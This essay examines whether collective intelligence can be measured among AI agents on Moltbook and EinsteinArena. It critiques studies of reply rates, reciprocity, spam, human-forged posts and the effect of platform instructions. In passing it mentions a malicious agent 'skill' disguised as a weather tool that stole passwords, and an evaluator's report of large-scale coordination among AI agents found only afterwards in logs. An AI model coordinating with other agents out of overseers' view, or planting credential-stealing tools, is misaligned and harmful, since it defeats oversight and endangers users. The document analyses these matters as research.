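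The defence would hold if one published figure were correct. Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) state in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* that 93.5 percent of Moltbook's posts receive no replies. If so, the exam questions drew replies less often than ordinary posts, but the premise problems drew them slightly more often and the counting games much more often. However, the figure is hard to reconcile with an average depth near 1, and it may be the share of comments that received no replies. Counting the unanswered posts in the public data could settle this.

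In the earlier study, Li, Li and Zhou also published their own posts asking the agents about influential users and notable posts. According to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*, 15 of these 45 posts (33 percent) drew comments. Only five drew a comment that named another user or post, and most of those references were invalid. The 33 percent participation rate is close to the 30 percent for counting games and about 20 times the rate for exam questions. Moltbook's agents answer some kinds of post much more readily than others, so no single participation rate describes the population.

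### What silence can mean

On Moltbook, 2,123 exam questions got no response, and Li and colleagues can't tell whether the agents were unable to answer, had no interest or never saw the posts. Based on their data alone, the share of all the questions that the agents could have answered if they had tried could be anywhere from 0.14 percent, if they would have failed all the ignored ones, to 98.5 percent, if they would have solved them all. The scores of single models make the upper end of that range very unlikely, but those scores come from a different test.

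Inability is the least likely explanation at the two lower levels. Language models can count in threes, and nearly all the agents that attempted the arithmetic got it right. Li and colleagues agree that the main limitation is the lack of interaction, not the intelligence of individual agents. At the top level, inability would explain wrong answers better than silence, since a language model will usually attempt a hard question when asked directly.

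Agents may have had no reason to answer. Chen and colleagues note that taking part in Moltbook is optional, and that the agents also work as personal assistants or programmers. What they do on the site depends heavily on their instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared successive versions of the checklist that Moltbook gives its agents, and found that agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became an explicit step. An agent without a step for solving other agents' problems may therefore leave them alone, even if it could solve them. However, *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that the site's own instructions suggested asking "for advice on a tricky problem", so a post that poses a problem isn't out of place there.

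Agents may also never have seen the posts. Wilson and colleagues instructed their agents to fetch the 25 newest posts in each session and comment on three. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied a period when about 23 new posts appeared every minute on average, so a post would have stayed among the newest 25 for just over a minute. They found a median wait of 55 seconds for a first comment, which suggests that many agents do look at new posts and that a post without an early reply has little chance of getting one later.

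How many agents would see a post in that minute depends on how many visit. If 10,000 agents each checked the newest 25 posts once every half hour, about 365 of them would load any given post. If only 100 agents did so, three or four would. These two cases imply very different things about the agents. When *m* agents see a post and each replies independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one replies is

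1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ.

With 365 readers, each would have to reply to about one exam question in 22,000 to produce the observed 1.6 percent. With three or four readers, each would have to reply to about one in 220. The results fit either a large audience that almost never replies or a much smaller one that replies more often. The number of registered agents doesn't help much in estimating the audience, because most of them do nothing. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) counted 46,872 agents in a dataset of about half the posts from the first 12 days.

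The formula also assumes that agents decide independently, which is doubtful. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) points out that agents with the same input respond with the same probabilities, so their choices tend to coincide. If many Moltbook agents run on similar models and follow the same checklist, a shared habit of skipping exam questions would leave thousands of them unanswered. The 2,123 unanswered questions would then be closer to a single observation of that habit than to 2,123 independent failures.

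Finally, some agents may have posted answers that nobody could see. Wilson and colleagues found that a comment stays invisible if the agent fails the site's screening puzzle or runs out of time, and that agents kept running after reaching the site's activity limits without producing anything the public could see. Neither problem is likely to explain thousands of silent threads, but both make silence a little less informative.

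These explanations matter less to someone who only wants to know what happens when she posts a problem on Moltbook. For example, if the insurer hoped to get help with claims there, a participation rate of 1.6 percent would be reason enough to go elsewhere. Li and colleagues asked whether collective intelligence emerges spontaneously, so they can fairly count a failure to respond as a result. But poor performance under these conditions is weak evidence of what the same agents could do together if they tried.

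### The missing controls

Researchers could separate the explanations with four additions to the test. The most direct would be a record of which agents loaded each post. Moltbook's servers could in principle keep one, but outsiders would need the company's help. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) notes that outside researchers can help design a platform's experiments but have no direct access to its infrastructure. Outside researchers could still estimate exposure by running their own agents. Wilson and colleagues kept thirteen agents on the site for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Researchers could use logs from agents like these to measure how often a probe appeared among the posts they fetched.

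Such logs would also show where agents look. Two of the thirteen agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, commented only in the general discussion community all week, while another commented in eleven communities. A probe in a mathematics community might never reach agents like the first two.

The test also needs matched ordinary posts. For every exam question, a probing agent could publish an ordinary post of similar length in the same community at the same time of day, from an account of the same age and reputation. If the ordinary posts drew replies 60 percent of the time and the exam questions only 2 percent, the agents would be avoiding the questions. If both rates were 2 percent, the cause would more likely be the accounts or the site. Platform-wide averages can't replace this comparison because they mix new accounts with famous ones.

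Li and colleagues also had no human forum for comparison, and people might not do better. A stranger who posted 2,158 exam questions on a general discussion site might get few answers and many complaints, and a 30 percent response to a counting game could be high by human standards. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) offer a model for a comparison study in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*. They used Reddit accounts that appeared to belong to people or to bots to give users symbolic awards, each with one of four explanations, and then tracked what the users did. One explanation was that the user had won a random draw, so the researchers could compare awards that carried praise with one that didn't. To adapt this design to the Superminds Test, researchers could post the same tasks on Moltbook and on a forum for people, alongside neutral posts on both.

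The fourth control is a group of agents told to take part. Researchers could recruit a few hundred agents, tell half to attempt any problem they come across, and leave the other half with their usual instructions. If the first half solved problems together and the second half ignored the problems, the silence on Moltbook would reflect what agents are told to do. If the first half answered but never built on one another's comments, Li and colleagues would have much better evidence of a collective failure. The groups would have to be large, since *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably infer collective behaviour from that of individual agents.

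Instructions might not be enough. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes results from Silo-Bench, a set of tasks in which each agent holds only part of the information and must coordinate with the others to succeed. In more than 1,600 runs, the agents communicated actively but failed to turn their messages into correct joint answers. On the hardest tasks, groups of 50 or more never succeeded. Those agents were all taking part, so silence can't explain their failure. Li and colleagues may therefore be right that large groups of agents are bad at reasoning together, even though their own test can't show it.

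### When agents come for the problems

Another open population produced a very different result. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website that opened in March 2026 with a list of unsolved mathematical problems. As on Moltbook, different people run the agents and no agent has to do anything, but the site exists for solving the problems. Each problem has a public program that scores solutions, a leaderboard of the best ones, and a discussion forum. By May, agents had beaten the best known results on 11 of the 15 problems.

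One of the problems is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. For coins on a flat table, the answer is six. In eleven dimensions nobody knows the answer, and the best known arrangement had 593 spheres. Agents on the site tried to fit 594, and the program scored each attempt by how much the spheres overlapped, with zero for a valid arrangement.

The agents appear to have built on one another's work. An agent called Gradient found an arrangement with an overlap of 0.156, and others made only small improvements to it for a long time. Then alpha_omega_agents submitted a different arrangement with an overlap of 0.0119. Several agents refined that one, and KawaiiCorgi finished it in two steps. It first replaced the scoring formula with one that is easier to minimise, then noticed that certain quantities were very close to whole numbers and made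 them exact. The leaderboard made the best solutions public, so KawaiiCorgi could start from alpha_omega_agents' work.

Bianchi and colleagues credit the platform with raising the record from 593 to 604 spheres. But in their detailed account, the agents on the site reached 594, and the researchers then had agents extend the method to 604. The open population contributed one extra sphere and the technique that made the other ten possible.

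This is much better evidence of cooperation than anything in the Superminds Test, and it shows that agents in an open population can make progress on a problem someone else has posted. It doesn't establish strong synergy, because nobody tested the best single agent alone with the same total computation. Some of the ideas may also have come from people, since the operators don't have to identify themselves or explain how much they helped.

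The two platforms also attract different agents. Someone who registers an agent on EinsteinArena presumably wants it to solve mathematical problems, whereas most agents on Moltbook have no such assignment. *Prove2Me* (2026) describes a similar site where agents split hard theorems into smaller problems and write proofs that a computer can check. Sites like these largely avoid the problem of agents not responding, because the agents are there to work, but the stored data can't show how often they fail. EinsteinArena doesn't keep submissions that fall short of an agent's own best score, so a researcher can count the records agents broke but not the attempts it took.

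## Whether ability can be read from what AI agents do unprompted

Most researchers who study Moltbook download its posts, comments and votes and infer from them what kind of group the agents form, without ever posting a problem there themselves. Although they draw on much the same public data, their conclusions conflict. Garcia and colleagues write that AI agents "may show complex emergent behaviors similar to those observed in human groups". Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that Moltbook has the form of a social network without the function.

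### Six studies of one site

The six studies in the table all begin around the site's launch in late January 2026, but they stop at different dates and measure different things. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, by David Holtz of Columbia Business School, covers only the first three and a half days. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), covers what agents discuss and who replies to whom. In their study of socialisation, Li, Li and Zhou asked whether contact with other agents changes what an agent writes.

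| Study | Data end | Measures | Main results | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* | 31 January | Reply network, repeated text | Short paths between agents, but they return only 20% of links; 34% of messages are exact duplicates | The agents may only be imitating social life |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | 4 February | Topics, tone, reply network | A few hubs and few returned links | Technical coordination shapes the network more than conversation does |
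| Li, Li and Zhou | 8 February | Change in each agent's posts | No shift towards upvoted posts, or towards posts the agent commented on | Agents interact without influencing one another |
| Chen and colleagues | 16 February | Kinds of post, replies | About nine statements per question; 93% of comments address the post, not another comment | "Parallel monologue" |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | Replies, votes, content, the site's instructions | Agents return 3.3% of links; 65% of replies have no argumentative connection to what they answer | Form without function |
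| Garcia and co-authors | 6 October | Distribution and timing of comments and votes | Mostly the same regularities as on human sites | Collective behaviour has a similar structure to people's |

Some of the disagreement comes from when the data were collected. In Holtz's data, 95 percent of posts got at least one comment. The figure is 81 percent in the data that Li, Li and Zhou collected up to 8 February, and 40 percent in the data that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected up to 9 March. A researcher who stopped collecting in January would have described a much more responsive group than one who started in March.

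These counts also give a baseline for the exam questions in the Superminds Test, only 1.6 percent of which drew a reply. Even if only 40 percent of ordinary posts get a reply, that rate is 25 times as high, so the agents ignored the exam questions far more than ordinary posts. The claim that 93.5 percent of Moltbook's posts go unanswered probably comes from a misreading of Holtz, who gives 93.5 percent as the share of *comments* without a reply.

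### Shape and reciprocity

Garcia and Holtz agree on many of the facts, including that a small part of the site attracts most of the activity and that discussions grow wide without growing deep. They disagree about what these patterns are evidence of.

Garcia and his co-authors compare patterns of activity on Moltbook and human sites. One of their measures is the number of comments per post. On Moltbook it has a heavy tail, meaning that very large discussions are rare but far more common than they would be under a bell curve. Among posts with over 100 comments, the number of posts with *k* comments falls roughly as *k*^−2.22, so posts with 400 comments are about a fifth as common as posts with 200. Human discussions on Reddit also have a heavy tail, with an exponent between 1.7 and 1.9.

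A simple rule that involves no reading at all gives a similar curve. Suppose each new comment goes to a post with a probability proportional to one plus the number of comments already there, perhaps because the feed puts busy posts at the top. If posts make up a fraction *a* of everything new on the site and comments make up the rest, a model that Herbert Simon published in 1955 gives an exponent of

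1 + 1/(1 − *a*).

Without the posts that spammers flooded, Garcia's data contain about 4.2 million posts and nearly 10 million comments, which gives an *a* of about 0.3 and an exponent of about 2.4. The model is too crude to be right in detail, but it shows that agents could produce a heavy tail just by commenting on whatever they see first.

The same goes for timing. On Moltbook, as on Twitter, a discussion grows at a rate roughly inversely proportional to the post's age. If agents load the newest posts first, discussion of older posts will slow whether or not the agents have lost interest. Moltbook copied Reddit's votes, feeds and threads, which Garcia and his co-authors treat as an advantage because it lets them compare agents with people on similar sites. But the similarities they find may come from the sites' shared design.

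Garcia and his co-authors find one clear difference between the agents and people. On Reddit, upvotes grow in proportion to comments. On Moltbook, they grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79, so a discussion with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes. The researchers tested four explanations, including the possibility that votes stop arriving before comments do, and rejected all of them. A general reluctance to vote can't explain the difference either, since it would reduce upvotes by the same proportion in small and large discussions. This finding about the agents' behavior is well tested, but we can infer little from it about their abilities.

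Holtz began by drawing a link from one agent to another whenever the first replied to the second. Over 97 percent of the agents belong to one connected network, and the average chain between two of them has fewer than three links. Networks like this, with short chains and tight local clusters, are called small worlds, and human social networks usually have this form.

But Holtz doesn't accept a small world as evidence of social life, because many other networks have the same form. He also measures reciprocity, the share of links that run both ways. He counted 70,145 links between 63,246 pairs of agents, so 6,899 pairs had a link in each direction. Those pairs account for 13,798 links, or 19.7 percent of the total. He cites rates of 30 to 70 percent for some human networks.

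A single spam account can push the two measures in opposite directions. Suppose 40 agents form 20 pairs, and the agents in each pair reply only to each other. All 40 links are returned, and no chain leads from one pair to another. Then a spam account replies to each of the 40 agents with an advertisement. Now only half of the 80 links are returned, and any two agents are at most two links apart. The group looks much better connected but much less sociable, although the 20 conversations haven't changed. Moltbook had accounts somewhat like this one. In Holtz's data, half the agents replied to no more than one other agent, but the average was nearly 12 because a few replied to huge numbers.

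The 3.3 percent reciprocity that Zerhoudi and colleagues report is probably too low, because their program missed some nested replies, and authors answer commenters in nested replies. Still, their figure and Holtz's are both below the usual range for people.

Neither researcher measured problem-solving, and reciprocity would be a poor substitute. Two agents that exchange greetings all day have perfect reciprocity. On EinsteinArena, agents took one another's arrangements of spheres from a leaderboard and improved them, which they could do without replying to anyone.

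### How much a comment has to do with a post

Zerhoudi and colleagues also examined whether comments respond to the post's content. They divided the number of distinct words a comment shares with its post by the number of distinct words in both combined. The average was about 3 percent (elsewhere in the paper it is 0.7), and they concluded that comments are generic.

This measure gives a low score to almost any short reply to a long post. If a post contains 100 different words, a comment contains 20, and they have 5 in common, the overlap is 5/115, or 4 percent, even though a quarter of the comment's vocabulary also appears in the post. Zerhoudi and colleagues don't report the same calculation for Reddit, which would show whether 3 percent is unusual.

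Better evidence comes from a language model trained to recognise arguments in public debates and on social media. It classified 65 percent of replies as having no argumentative connection to what they answered, 34 percent as supporting it with an argument and only 0.01 percent as disagreeing. The near absence of disagreement is striking, if the model can detect how agents disagree. But if a third of replies offer supporting arguments, it is an exaggeration to say that the function of a social network is absent.

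### Similarity and contagion

Agents on Moltbook often sound alike. Holtz found the phrase "my human", meaning an agent's owner, in 9 percent of messages, and suggests that it became a cultural norm on the site. Agents may have picked up the phrase from one another's posts, which would be contagion, or they could all use it because they run on the same language model or follow the same instructions. Few agents name their model in their profile, but among those that do, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 89 percent name Claude, Anthropic's model.

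Shared models can also make it look as if ideas spread through comments. Suppose half the agents run on a model that writes about memory in 60 percent of its posts, and the other half on a model that does so in 10 percent. They choose posts to comment on in the same proportions, and nothing they read affects what they write. After commenting on a post about memory, an agent's next post will be about memory with probability

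(0.6² + 0.1²) / (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.53.

After commenting on a post about something else, the probability is

(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.4 + 0.9) = 0.25.

Agents are twice as likely to write about memory after commenting on it, but only because the comment indicates which model the agent runs on. An observer who didn't account for the model might conclude that the topic spreads from agent to agent.

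Comparing each agent with its own past avoids this mistake, because the agents that comment on memory were already writing about it 53 percent of the time. Li, Li and Zhou made this comparison with software that represents the meaning of a post as a list of numbers, which let them calculate how similar two posts are. For each comment, they checked whether the agent's next 20 posts were more similar to the post it had commented on than its previous 20 were. They repeated the calculation with random posts from the same day, in case the whole site had moved towards a topic in the news. On average, the agents' posts did not become more similar to the ones they had commented on.

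A similar test looked at the effect of votes. It took the three posts with the best scores and the three with the worst from ten consecutive posts by one agent, then checked whether the agent's next ten posts were more like the best ones. Shuffling the scores at random gave about the same results, so the agents didn't seem to learn from votes.

This is a much better test of influence than counting similar posts, but it could miss real influence in several ways:

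- An agent needed 40 posts around a comment to enter the first test and 20 posts to enter the second. The average author in the data had written between seven and eight, so the results describe unusually busy accounts.
- If a comment influenced only the agent's next post, averaging over 20 posts would reduce the effect to a twentieth of its size.
- More than half of the posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected got no upvotes. The best and worst of an agent's ten posts may often have differed by a single vote or none, which leaves little to learn from.
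- The checklist that Moltbook gives its agents had no step for looking at replies to their own posts until about 1 March, so many agents may not have seen how their posts had done.

*The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites work that found the opposite, with agents shifting their content towards patterns that win upvotes. Garcia and his co-authors also believe that agents follow majorities and favour popular content. This could be true even if Li, Li and Zhou are right, because agents might copy one another in choosing which posts to comment on and still write about their usual subjects. Li, Li and Zhou's results are fair evidence that comments and votes had little effect on the topics of busy accounts in the first two weeks, but weak evidence that agents can't learn from one another.

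### People behind the posts

An observer also needs to know whether agents wrote the posts. According to *The Moltbook Illusion*, the site let anyone with an API key (a kind of password for programs) post in the name of any registered agent. The paper also reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute investigated several of the screenshots behind international headlines about AI consciousness. He either traced them to people's marketing accounts or found that the posts didn't exist on the site.

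Forged posts weaken some conclusions more than others. If people wrote one post in a thousand, the average length of a discussion would hardly change. But people share the posts that seem cleverest or strangest, so anyone who wants attention has a reason to forge that kind. A claim that agents can do something is unsupported if its only evidence is one famous post that a person wrote.

Garcia and his co-authors argue that there is too much activity for people to be directing each interaction. The timing of actions supports this. Zerhoudi and colleagues found an account with nearly 59,000 actions, half of which came within 0.012 seconds of the previous one, faster than anyone could type. However, this shows only that a program sent the messages. A person may have written the text in advance or told an agent what to say.

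It is also hard to know how many people are involved. Garcia and his co-authors report that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 people controlling the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked instead at the accounts on X that owners had linked to their agents. They found 106,916 accounts, all but eight linked to a single agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms.

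Both counts could be correct. Wiz included every registration, and most registered agents never post. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted X accounts, and one person can open many. About 71 percent of those accounts had no biography and only the default picture, as we would expect if some owners had opened them just to register agents. Ownership matters for any claim that agents agree with one another, because 88 agents with the same owner may be repeating one person's instructions.

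### Spam and duplicates

A few accounts can dominate the totals, so an average over comments may describe only a handful of programs. Garcia and his co-authors found that about half of all stored comments were on the 0.8 percent of posts that spammers had flooded. In the data that Li, Li and Zhou used, the three busiest accounts wrote about a quarter of the 1.8 million comments. In Holtz's data, seven templates made up 16 percent of all messages.

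Removing spam is necessary, but the rule used can affect the result. Garcia and his co-authors exclude a post if fewer than half of its comments are unique, or if the number of different authors is less than 20 percent of the number of comments. If either condition is enough, the rule would also remove long conversations between two agents, the kind of sustained exchange Holtz was looking for. Once two agents had exchanged 11 comments, the ratio of authors to comments would be 2/11, or 18 percent.

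Researchers also disagree about what counts as spam. In early February, thousands of posts on Moltbook contained commands for creating units of a cryptocurrency. Li, Li and Zhou describe this as spontaneous and as a sign that agents can coordinate rapidly at large scale when they have an incentive. Chen and colleagues treat such posts as spam. They compared two copies of the site taken a week apart and found that Moltbook had deleted 57,093 posts, 87 percent of which contained typical spam words, mostly from these commands.

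A researcher can't tell from the log alone which description is right. If thousands of agents had each discovered the scheme from other agents' posts, that would be an impressive case of collective behaviour, but a few people running scripts from many accounts would leave nearly the same posts. The researcher would also need to know who controlled the accounts and what instructions the agents had.

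### Instructions behind unprompted behaviour

The only prompts from researchers in these studies were the 45 questions that Li, Li and Zhou posted, but the site also prompted the agents through its checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files to find out when the instructions changed, and compared activity before and after the changes.

On 8 February, for example, Moltbook limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. The average number of actions on an agent's first day fell from 33 to 4. Nearly three times as many agents joined in the week after the change as in the week before, so the newcomers may also have differed from earlier ones. Either way, the drop in activity is not good evidence of a similar drop in ability.

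Another change came around 1 March, when Moltbook told agents not to post just because time had passed. Posts per day fell by 48 percent. These comparisons have no control group, but they make it hard to treat the volume of activity as a trait of the agents.

The March checklist also made it an agent's first priority to reply to activity on its own posts. Until then, 91 percent of authors had never commented in their own threads, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to the missing step. But in the four days of data after the change, authors took part in 12.7 percent of threads, compared with 13.1 percent before. Either four days was too short for the new checklist to have an effect, or the instructions were not the main reason authors rarely took part.

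The same caution applies to Chen and colleagues' finding that the average number of comments per post fell from 31.7 in the first 11 days to 1.7 in mid-February, even though Moltbook had removed most of the spam. They suggest that the novelty wore off and agents went back to their main work. Whatever the cause, records from the first and third weeks would give very different impressions of agents that had presumably changed very little.

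### What a log can and cannot establish

Logs may show abilities that a test would miss because nobody thought to look for them. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that it had found large-scale coordination among OpenAI's agents in logs after the event.

A smaller example comes from Moltbook. OpenClaw users can install "skills", files that give an agent new capabilities. Chen and colleagues quote a post reporting that an agent had scanned all 286 skills in a public collection and found one that was disguised as a weather tool and stole passwords. The post received 4,936 upvotes. If the report is true, an agent found a threat and another account warned the rest of the site. No test battery in the studies of human groups or AI teams includes a task like that. The episode would be stronger evidence of the agents' own ability if we knew that no owner had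 asked for the scan.

One reliable case is enough to show that a group can do something under some conditions, but averages can hide such cases. Only 0.5 percent of the threads that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied went three levels deep, but one reached 47 levels, so at least some accounts on Moltbook can keep a chain of replies going. A researcher would have to read that thread before treating it as evidence of ability, because two programs stuck in a loop could also reach 47 levels.

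Logs can also show how often something happens if they are complete or the researcher knows what is missing. Moltbook returns at most 100 comments per request, and Chen and colleagues collected only the earliest 100 for each post. Early comments are more likely to address the post directly, so the researchers acknowledge that their figure of 93 percent may be too high for busy discussions. They found the same pattern in the last week, when most posts had fewer than 100 comments, so the limit can't explain the whole pattern.

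It is much harder to show from unprompted activity that a group can't do something than that it can. Chen and colleagues found that only about one post in ten contains a question, but this doesn't mean the agents are bad at asking or answering. In the first phase, questions received 41 comments on average and statements received 31, so the agents did respond when another agent asked.

A log with no examples of a behaviour can still set an upper limit on how often it happens. If agents take each opportunity independently with probability *p*, the chance that they take none of *n* opportunities is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. If a log contained 1,000 clear opportunities for agents to correct one another's mistakes and they took none, we could be fairly confident that they take less than 0.3 percent of such opportunities under those conditions.

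If agents rarely correct mistakes unprompted, that shows a limit on their performance but not necessarily on their ability, since they might correct mistakes reliably if their checklist told them to. Measuring how often they correct mistakes also requires counting their opportunities to do so, which outsiders can't do without knowing which posts each agent has seen.
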